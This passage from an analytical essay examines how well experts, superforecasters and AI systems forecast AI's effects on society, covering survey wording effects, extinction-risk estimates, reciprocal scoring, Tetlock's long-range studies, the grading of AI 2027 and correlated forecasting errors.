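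The same survey asked how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040. The average expert gave a 35% chance that it will rank as a "technology of the century", like electricity, and another 35% that it will rank higher. Experts therefore expect a great deal of change, but this doesn't tell us what kind of society will result, since electricity reached both democracies and dictatorships. On a separate question, 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public said they expect AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. Someone could give that answer while expecting a few companies to own everything, if they also expected cheap medicine and a generous basic income.

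The difference between a vote share and a probability matters when someone uses the scenarios in a later calculation. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 0.08% chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 if progress is slow, and 1% if it is rapid. To combine these into one number, you need the chance of rapid progress. If that chance is 16%, the combined risk is about 0.23%, and if it is 46%, the combined risk is about 0.50% (treating moderate progress as slow, for simplicity). The panel's answer of 23% is consistent with both a 16% and a 46% chance of rapid progress.

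### Dividing the future into good and bad

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks them to suppose that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad (such as human extinction). These options cover every possibility without overlapping and don't require definitions of feudalism or dystopia, but each researcher has to decide what counts as good.

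In the 2023 survey, 68.3% of researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

AI Impacts also asks researchers for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, gives a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10%, up from a median of 5% in 2023. The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave much higher answers. Across all versions of the question, 26% of researchers gave a chance of at least 25%.

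The median can double from 5% to 10% when only a few respondents change their minds, because people tend to answer in round numbers. In the latest survey, 51% of researchers gave a chance of at least 10%. If three in every hundred researchers had said 5% instead, the median would probably still be 5%. In 2023, the share who gave at least 10% was already between 38% and 51%, depending on how AI Impacts worded the question.

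These answers don't convert easily into probabilities for Mostaque's futures. In digital feudalism some people still hold power, so a researcher could be certain it is coming and still put the chance of humans losing power at 0%. On the five-way question, that researcher might rate feudalism as bad, extremely bad or, if most people live comfortably enough, neutral.

Survey results also depend on who replies. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained. If, for illustration, those who replied gave an average of 18% and those who didn't would have given 8%, the average for everyone invited would be 9%. The gap could just as well go the other way, since researchers who expect the field to end in disaster may not want to fill in a questionnaire about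 it. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less.

Katja Grace says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the method that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the survey is. Its sample is certainly better than most. For comparison, the nonprofit Palisade Research recently published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI laboratories. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, SMARTmania's Czech report on the series, gives Geoffrey Irving's estimate of the chance of extinction as about a half and Neel Nanda's as 10% or more. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety staff are overrepresented, so an average of their estimates would mean very little, though the reasons they give are useful.

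### 5%, or one in 15 million

Even with a perfect sample, the wording of a question can change the answers substantially. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent loss of power from AI was 5%. Other researchers, chosen at random, were asked only about such catastrophes caused by people's inability to control AI. Their median was 10%, although the broader question also covers every one of those catastrophes. Naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine, as mentioning an invasion of Poland did for Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters.

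Forecast dates are just as sensitive to how the question is worded. In the latest round, the researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply by 2042, Portfolio reports. They gave machines an even chance of being able to fully take over every occupation by 2098. An occupation is arguably just a bundle of tasks, yet the dates are 56 years apart, and AI Impacts doesn't know why.

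Changing the form of the answer has the largest recorded effect on these estimates. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people how likely humans were to go extinct by 2100. According to Bouchard, the median was 5% among people who answered with a percentage. Among people who saw the odds of events such as being struck by lightning and filled in the blank in "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000.

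Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may answer 1% or 5% when asked for a percentage, because those feel like small numbers. The "1 in X" form prompts people to think in thousands or millions, and the lightning example shows them how small the probability of a rare event can be. The institute changed the form and added the examples at the same time, so this comparison can't show which had the larger effect.

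Both medians are hard to defend. An American's lifetime chance of dying in a road accident is roughly 1%, and many people who give human extinction a 5% chance would probably hesitate if told that this is five times as high. Someone who says 1 in 15 million but thinks there is a 1% chance of an all-out nuclear war this century must, to be consistent, be at least 99.999% sure that such a war would leave survivors. They must also think that engineered diseases and AI have almost no chance of causing extinction.

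The report author who replied to Bouchard saw this as a problem with measuring very low probabilities, separate from the general effect of wording. That seems mostly right, and it means the problem matters less for Mostaque's question. People who think feudalism has a 30% or 70% chance can express that as a percentage. If extinction is one entry on their list, lowering it from 5% to almost nothing frees only about 5 percentage points for the other entries. But when estimating the chance of extinction itself, the answer format can affect the result more than anything the respondent knows about AI.

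### Scoring forecasters against one another

Since nobody can wait until 2100 to pay the best forecasters, Ezra Karger, an economist who also works on LEAP, proposed a substitute with several colleagues in 2021. In reciprocal scoring, researchers divide skilled forecasters into two groups that can't talk to each other. Each person predicts the median answer that the other group will give. If a forecaster says *q* and the other group's median is *m*, the penalty is

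$$(q - m)^2$$

This resembles the Brier score but uses the other group's opinion instead of the outcome, so the researchers can calculate it as soon as both groups have answered.

The method relies on the truth being each forecaster's best guide to the other group's answer. If you know only that the other group is careful and has seen the same evidence, your best guess at its answer is the one you think the evidence supports. Its members reason the same way about you. Karger and his colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers they could check, and forecasters scored this way did about as well as those scored against the facts.

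Reciprocal scoring, like the Brier score, usually penalises anyone who exaggerates to rouse people. Someone who answers at random or hasn't heard the main arguments will also score badly, so researchers can use the scores to check that forecasters made an effort and know what well-informed people think.

Scoring people on how closely they match another group's forecast can't show whether well-informed people are right. Suppose you have studied the question for years and think feudalism has a 40% chance, but you expect the other group to say 5%. If they do, your penalty is about 0.12 for saying 40% and zero for saying 5%. The rule therefore gives you a reason to hide the knowledge that the others lack. Both groups might also settle on a well-known figure, such as the 10% median from AI Impacts, because each expects the other to have seen it.

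LEAP's vote is somewhat less vulnerable to this. The panel will choose its scenario in 2030, after seeing what AI can do, so a forecaster who disagrees with everyone today can still be proved right. Scores under reciprocal scoring don't depend on any later event.

The extinction experiment illustrates this weakness. If both groups answered in percentages, and everyone said 5% and correctly expected the others to say 5%, they would all get a perfect score. If both groups instead got the "1 in X" form with the lightning example, and everyone said 1 in 15 million and expected the others to say the same, they would all get a perfect score again, even though at least one of the two numbers must be badly wrong.

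Researchers could reduce the pressure to conform by asking each person for their own probability and a prediction of the other group's median, then scoring only the prediction. Someone who gives 40% and correctly predicts a median of 5% shows that they know the usual view and still reject it. That makes their reasons worth reading, although this method doesn't score the 40% itself.

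## How accurate long-range forecasts of society have been

Comparing old forecasts with what happened is a better test of accuracy than checking whether one group of forecasters agrees with another, but few old forecasts allow it. Many are too vague to mark right or wrong. Others, as Open Philanthropy notes, are precise but depend on figures that nobody published or that a government may have stopped collecting. The most useful records come from researchers who wrote exact questions, collected answers and waited for the outcomes.

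### Political experts over one to five years

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist now at the University of Pennsylvania, began measuring the accuracy of expert forecasts in the 1980s. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They typically gave probabilities for three outcomes, such as an economy growing faster, more slowly or at about the same rate. Most forecasts were for one to five years ahead.

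The experts were overconfident at the extremes. According to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), about 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and about 25% of the events they called certain didn't. On that record, a political outcome that an expert calls certain is roughly 75% likely. Mostaque predicted with the same certainty that there will be many internets by 2028.

The Brier score penalizes such mistakes fairly lightly. If 15 out of 100 events happen, a forecaster who gave each event a 0% chance averages 0.15, while one who gave each a 15% chance averages about 0.13, which is only slightly better. But someone who bet all their money against one of those 15 events would lose it all.

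*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the book's study, specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, and had trouble beating base rates when they forecast changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Forecasts of more distant events were less accurate, but the study had no results for anything more than five years away, so it couldn't show that longer forecasts are hopeless. The book became famous for a harsher finding. A summary by the Long Now Foundation, which hosted a talk by Tetlock, says that well-known pundits predict no better than a "dart-throwing chimp". The 2023 paper says the study didn't show this.

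### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Tetlock had also collected much longer-range forecasts, which he could check by 2022. In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters answered similar questions and also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions.

Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. Those three countries account for 5 of the 42 nuclear questions over 25 years, because Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists. Borders changed in 9 of the 40 cases, including Sudan, Kosovo and Ukraine.

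The table compares the average Brier scores of specialists in each subject, well-educated generalists, and a rule that always predicts the base rate. The rule has an unfair advantage, since it uses the true frequency of change in those years, which nobody could have known at the start.

| Subject and forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
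| Nuclear weapons: generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Nuclear specialists were only as accurate as the base rate over five years, when almost nothing happened, but over 25 years their error was about half as large. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the countries that went nuclear within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, while generalists gave 52% and 13%. When the specialists put the chance above 50%, they were also wrong less often, 23% of the time compared with 45% for the generalists.

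Specialists in borders did no better than generalists. Both groups beat the base rate, though their lead over it was small by 25 years. The specialists gave an average probability of 37% to the border changes that happened and 14% to those that didn't, so they could tell risky borders from safe ones but still thought most of the changes that happened were unlikely.

One explanation is that the nuclear specialists had a lasting rule to work from. In 1997 a specialist wrote that many countries could build a bomb but that powerful forces deterred most of them, and that South Asia and North Korea were the places to worry about. That reasoning held for decades. Specialists in secession may have had no rule that lasted as well.

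*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up to the study, uses another measure of the same skill, which is how often forecasters gave a country that went nuclear a higher probability than one that didn't. Specialists did so about 97% of the time in their 25-year forecasts, and generalists 89%. On borders, even the five-year forecasts scored only 86%. The paper attributes such high scores partly to easy questions and partly to unusually good forecasters.

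Another reason for caution is that only four of the forecasters in 1988 and eleven in 1997 counted as nuclear specialists, and they spent about a minute on each country. Forecasters also answered in steps of 10 percentage points and were instructed to round very small chances down to zero, so a 0% doesn't necessarily mean "impossible". Tetlock and colleagues say that their choice of easy questions from a placid period of history favored the forecasters.

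The forecasters also tended to underestimate how risk adds up over time. A steady 10% chance every five years comes to 41% over 25 years, but those whose first estimate was 10% or more usually raised their later estimates by too little. Anyone who made the same mistake about an end state would overestimate its chance of lasting.

A single event can also reverse the ranking of forecasters, because those who give rare disasters lower probabilities score better until one happens. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 11% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the other forecasters gave 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, they would have scored worse, with an average error of 0.85 against 0.73.

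### Social scientists against simple models

Most people who write about AI and society make claims about public attitudes, polarisation or well-being, which can change faster than borders. *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella et al., 2023) tested whether social scientists can predict such trends. Teams of researchers received about three years of monthly American data on twelve measures, including support for each party, life satisfaction, and racial and gender bias.

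In the first tournament, 86 teams forecast the twelve months from May 2020. Six months later, 120 teams used newer data to make or update forecasts for the remaining six months. Grossmann and colleagues compared these forecasts with three simple models: one repeated the historical average, one let the last value drift at random, and one extended a straight line. In addition, 802 members of the public made forecasts for the first tournament.

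The social scientists beat all three models on only one of the twelve measures in the first tournament and on five in the second. All of those measures concerned racial or gender bias. In the second tournament, the straight-line forecast of political polarisation had about half the error of the scientists' forecasts. The scientists did significantly better than the public on four measures and no better on the other eight.

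To compare measures that use different units, Grossmann and colleagues divided the size of the error by the normal monthly movement:

$$\text{scaled error} = \frac{\text{average gap between forecast and outcome}}{\text{average change from one month to the next in the past data}}$$

A score of 1 means that the forecast missed by about as much as the measure had typically moved in a month. In the first tournament, the average score was 3.16 for the first six months and 2.59 for the last six, so the longer-range forecasts were more accurate. The pandemic had pushed many measures away from their usual levels, and some then drifted back.

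Forecasters who expect things to return to normal will do well after a temporary shock, but they would do poorly if the shock caused lasting change, as people who forecast feudalism or symbiosis think AI will.

Teams that used past data forecast more accurately than those that relied on theory and intuition alone, and simple models did better than complicated ones. Researchers who had published on a subject also forecast it more accurately. A team's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy, even though the teams were forecasting no more than a year ahead and had the relevant data. This is a reason to be wary of relying on a writer's certainty about the future.

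### What forecasters expected of AI in 2022

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI.

Three of the AI questions were about scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. A fourth was about when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which one did in July 2025. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what happened.

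| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (school and university subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The specialists gave each of these outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying these ratios would give evidence of about 65 to one in favour of the specialists' view of AI progress. But all four depend on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to a single piece of evidence, favouring that view by perhaps three to one.

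Both groups overestimated progress in green technology over the same period, so forecasters don't always underestimate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median specialist expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, but the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the specialists $3.50.

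Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat a rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat extending the trend either. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen.

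These results matter for longer forecasts because the two groups disagreed about the danger. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views. The superforecasters had been more wrong about how fast AI would improve, but that doesn't show that the specialists were right about the danger.

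The tournament doesn't support that conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute compared people's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-run risk and found correlations that were all close to zero, so people who forecast the near future well were about as worried about 2100 as the others. A person can also be right that AI will improve quickly and wrong that it will escape human control, because the danger depends on more than the speed of improvement.

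The test was also weak. The participants differed little in overall accuracy, and a question on which nearly everyone correctly gives a low probability does little to separate good forecasters from bad ones. Another batch of questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%.

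### Two stories about the near future

In 2021, before most people had used a chatbot, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the reviewers of Carlsmith's tree, published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says "He got it all right", then lists exceptions. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-made propaganda that didn't happen.

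The blog's author helped to write *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, so this assessment isn't independent. It lists hits and misses without a Brier score, because the story gave no probabilities. The technical forecast about the game and the political forecast about export controls both had the right event but the wrong date. The propaganda forecast was about how technology would affect society, and the expected effect did not appear. Second Thoughts quotes one of the *AI 2027* team acknowledging that such propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared".

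*AI 2027* is harder to judge as a forecast because its writers knew that such a detailed story was unlikely to come true exactly. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who helped write the scenario, describes a trade-off between making vague claims that are more likely to be true and giving specific details that people can examine. The scenario's overall timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writers began.

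The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the pace of actual AI progress with the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. For example, if AI takes nine months to reach a level that it reaches in six months in the scenario, progress is running at 67% of the predicted pace. On this measure, AI progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

The 65% average depends on how the graders group the predictions, because it comes from averaging the categories. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, since seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. The length of coding task that AI could complete was on schedule compared with the model's central projection, but grew at 66% of the predicted pace compared with a graph that the team had published with an error in it.

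The forecast of how much AI would speed up AI research got an especially low grade. In a comment on Second Thoughts, one of the graders attributed this mostly to the team having lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. A poor grade for pace can therefore reflect a mistake about conditions when the forecast was made, as well as one about the future.

OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, later than the story's predicted date of June.

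The graders found most of the story's descriptions of 2025 accurate, such as AI agents that impressed people in demonstrations but proved unreliable in use. They admit that some were easy because they were already true when the story came out. The story was clearly wrong about competition, putting its leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, when the graders now estimate the real lead at no more than two months. The size of the lead is better evidence about the odds of feudalism than a test score is, because a company with a short lead has less chance to lock competitors out.

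A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* points out that nobody can grade the claim "the model was aligned" until something goes badly wrong. Most of the political events in *AI 2027* take place in 2026 and 2027, so the grades for 2025 hardly test its predictions about governments.

### Technical and social predictions compared

An AI Digest survey allows a more direct comparison, because the same 421 people forecast both kinds of outcome for the end of 2025. The research group Epoch AI reports the results in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The last column shows by what factor the median forecast was too high or too low.

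| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 times too low |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.03 times too low |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 1.09 times too high |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 1.2 times too low |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% | 1.3 times too low |
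| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.9 times too low |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% | 3.2 times too high |

The forecasters were much more accurate on the technical questions than on the social ones, where they underestimated some outcomes and overestimated others. Companies earned about twice as much from AI as forecast, while the public worried less than a third as much as forecast. Raising every answer to correct for a general underestimation of AI would have made the error about public worry larger.

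Part of the difference arises because a test score can't exceed 100%, so a forecast of 60% can't be too low by even a factor of two, whereas revenue has no ceiling. The tests can also be faulty. When OpenAI audited 138 difficult problems from SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it found defective tests in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. A system that hadn't seen the answers might have struggled to score above 84%, which is lower than both the survey's median forecast and the 85% that *AI 2027* had predicted for mid-2025.

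The revenue question also had a problem, because the survey gave people a starting figure of $4.7 billion, partly based on data from August 2024, but the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Still, even someone who started from the true figure and expected revenue to triple would have forecast $19.2 billion.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score of those medians is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time. These ratings depend partly on what models can do and partly on what the company decides to announce, so they don't fit fully on either side of the comparison.

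Epoch AI suggests that the social forecasts were worse partly because people had less good data to extrapolate. The results of Grossmann and colleagues suggest that better data might not be enough. Politics was one of the hardest subjects to forecast, even though their figures on party support came from reputable national polls and were among their most reliable data. Some of the bias measures, which came from volunteers on a website, were among the easiest to forecast.

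The accuracy of a forecast seems to depend more on whether a steady trend or a lasting cause continues through the forecast period than on whether the question is technical or social. Tetlock's specialists did well over 25 years on whether governments would build nuclear weapons, a political question, while the 2022 tournament participants were far off on AI test results three years ahead. Over a single year, AI test scores followed a steady trend, but public concern did not.

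### What the record covers

All the scored forecasts for more than about five years ahead come from Tetlock's samples of 13 and 34 people, and cover two subjects that he chose because they change slowly. The AI forecasts are for one to five years ahead, mainly of test scores, computing power, company finances and a few policies. In the AI Digest's one-year survey, the median forecasts ranged from almost exactly right on two of the tests to more than three times too high on public concern. The largest error was in the 2022 tournament, where the median specialist's forecast for carbon capture was 60 times too high.

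None of these studies scored a forecast of a society's end state. Nobody asked the forecasters to predict who would own most of the world's productive machines, or whether people without jobs would keep their political power. Good results on other questions don't show that forecasts on these would be accurate. The closest question was whether a country's borders would change, which anyone can check afterwards on a map.

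## Why probabilities of end states resist calibration

When people call a probability "poorly calibrated", they sometimes mean that a record shows the forecaster's numbers are wrong, as it did for the political experts in Tetlock's early study. At other times they mean that there is no record, so nobody can tell whether the number is any good.

A forecaster with a bad record can still be useful. If the events that someone calls 80% likely happen 60% of the time, you can read their next 80% as 60%. People who build AI forecasting systems routinely make this kind of correction. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which combines eleven analyses by Metaculus, reports that the correction improved the systems' average Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

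Forecasters have no record of past outcomes against which to correct their probabilities for end states. A critic can fairly object that Mostaque has given no reason to trust his odds, but this doesn't show that they are too high, since they could just as easily be too low.

### Thirty forecasts, and one end state

Suppose one forecaster's 80% events happen 80% of the time, and another's happen only 60% of the time. You want to tell them apart from their records, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly accusing the good forecaster and an 80% chance of catching the bad one. The number of independent 80% forecasts you need from each is roughly

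$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2} + 0.84\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}}{0.8 - 0.6}\right)^2 \approx 29$$

where 1.645 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that match the 5% and the 80%. Out of 30 such events, the good forecaster can expect 24 to happen and the bad one 18. If you fail anyone with 20 or fewer, you will wrongly fail the good forecaster about 6% of the time and catch the bad one about 82% of the time.

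Smaller errors take many more forecasts to detect. It takes about 110 forecasts to tell 80% from 70%, and about 420 to tell 80% from 75%. Correlated outcomes raise the number further. If the events come in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, you need 90 forecasts to learn as much as from 30 independent ones. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a live trial in which 64 market questions were too few to distinguish an AI system's accuracy from the market's.

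Society's end state will provide only one result to check forecasts against, and there won't be another soon, because an end state lasts by definition.

The best hope of calibrating a forecast about feudalism is therefore to look at the forecaster's record on other questions, such as elections. But that record helps only if the forecaster is about as good at predicting the future of society as at predicting elections.

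### Feedback that arrives too late

A weather forecaster can check tomorrow's forecast within a day and adjust. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) points out that long-range forecasters get few chances to predict, check and improve. A forty-year-old who gives odds today on the state of society in 2060 will be in their mid-seventies when the outcome is known. Forecasters also have little incentive to be accurate, since few people will lose a job in 2060 over a forecast they made in 2026. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* lists unclear or weak rewards for accuracy among the faults of past long-range forecasting.

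One substitute is to practise by forecasting past events whose outcomes you don't know. This is easier for AI systems than for people. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, developers can wipe a system's memory, give it a snapshot of old data, and see how different instructions would have changed its predictions. But a language model may have read about the outcome during training, and *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that models can't pretend not to know things.

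Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes the ideal experiment as removing all knowledge of modern events from an AI and then asking it to forecast them. An AI that knew nothing of events after 1900 could practise on the world wars and the break-up of the European empires. That would be better long-range training than any forecaster has had, but it would all come from societies that still needed human workers.

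### Does skill on short questions carry over?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews forecasts of when AGI will arrive. (Language models drafted most of this RAND report, and RAND researchers directed, checked and revised it.) Since AGI hasn't arrived, nobody has a track record of forecasting it. Someone who is well calibrated on whether an AI will score above 90% on a particular test next year might still be poorly calibrated on when AI will match human intelligence.

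It's also unclear whom to trust. Sarma and colleagues found no evidence on how much weight to give AI researchers' knowledge of AI and superforecasters' knowledge of forecasting. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI in which experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from those of earlier, failed predictions. They rate growth in computing power as a robust signal and specific dates as a weak one. Estimates of the odds of feudalism should be weaker still, because feudalism depends on when AGI arrives and on what owners, voters and governments then do.

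Forecasting habits that work over a year can also mislead over decades. *Hurdles of using forecasting* gives the example of "things will change more slowly than you think", which is good advice for short-term questions. If an institution has a 3% chance of breaking down each year (an invented rate), someone who always predicts that it will survive is right 97% of the time over one year but 40% over thirty.

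Forecasts can be partly tested before the outcome is known. A forecaster who expects to raise an estimate next year should raise it now, so a careful forecaster's revisions shouldn't keep going in a predictable direction. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median date by which machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023, and then to 2042 in the latest round. Two moves in the same direction could easily be chance. A long run of them would suggest that researchers were too slow to change their minds, though it wouldn't show that the newest date was right. Nobody has asked a panel every year for the odds of an end state such as feudalism, but starting to do so would take little effort.

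### The AI forecasters of 2026

AI systems now rival the best human forecasters on short-term questions. ForecastBench compares the accuracy of AI systems and superforecasters on questions about economic data, conflicts and prediction markets. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. For the top system, from the company Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that a gap at least as large would appear 41% of the time if the two were equally accurate. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, it was between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't rule out a real difference in accuracy.

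Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The institute had acknowledged this and plans to collect new human forecasts this autumn. Metaculus's top forecasters had also beaten the AI systems in every comparison Metaculus ran up to May 2026. But on 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, Hindustan Times reports, and other AIs came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

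Whoever is ahead, the contest covers only weeks and months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons. Human forecasting skill also declines as the horizon lengthens. In a 2015 study, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't about as well as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. That is a large advantage, but it was measured over less than a year.

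AI systems have also struggled with conditional questions, such as how likely one event is if another happens first. About a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. This matters because each of Mostaque's futures depends on how people respond to AI. The institute is now testing AI systems on Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on as often as they like, so they aren't limited to one trial. However, the results will describe a game whose designers wrote its rules.

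In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. They gave 1% and 2.2%. He supports such a treaty and didn't accept the figures, because the question was too unlike those on which the systems had proved themselves. He admits that it looks bad to reject them the first time they challenge his views. His reason is good, but it would apply just as much if they had given 60%. It is therefore better to decide whether to trust an AI forecaster about an end state such as feudalism before seeing its answer.

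### When everyone makes the same mistake

If no individual has a useful record, it might seem safer to average many people. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) explains that averaging works because forecasters' errors are partly independent, so the errors cancel while the information that forecasters share remains. If each forecaster's typical error is *σ*, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*, the typical error of an average of *n* forecasters is

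$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

If each forecaster is typically off by 20 percentage points and their errors are independent, the average of 100 forecasts is typically off by about 2 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is off by about 14 points, and adding a million forecasters would barely improve it.

Forecasters who disagree widely can still have correlated errors. Four people could put the chance of feudalism at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and all be too low if the right figure were 70%. You need to know the outcomes to measure how errors are correlated. The builders of AI forecasters can do this on questions that resolve soon, and one successful team added xAI's Grok to its mix of models because Grok's errors were less like the others'. Nobody can choose a panel of forecasters for end states in this way.

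Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors. They also argue that surveys, markets and computing-based models have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and that agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence. How much it does so depends on how independent the methods are. For example, a survey respondent and a prediction-market trader may have seen the same graph of AI progress.

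AI could make this worse. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites research showing that people who see each other's predictions can become less accurate as a group. It describes AI as a new kind of influence, a single authoritative source that many people consult in private. If a thousand people each asked the same chatbot about feudalism and then answered a survey, their answers would look like a thousand independent opinions. Reciprocal scoring wouldn't expose any mistake they shared, because it rewards them for predicting one another's answers.

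Forecasts of AI progress may already contain a shared error. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated this progress year after year. One of its examples is the 5% chance they gave this summer to AI solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Some experts see the misses since 2022 as "one big correlated failure", because AI's abilities tend to improve together, and expect better forecasts from now on. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from a base rate and adjusting slightly doesn't work for AI. If they are right, anyone who uses that method to forecast AI's effect on society could be wrong for the same reason and in the same direction.

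### Forecasts that change what happens

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast changes what people do and therefore changes the outcome. An astronomer's forecast of an eclipse, by contrast, has no effect on the moon. Morgenstern concluded that economics and statistics alone could never produce a valid forecast of the economy.

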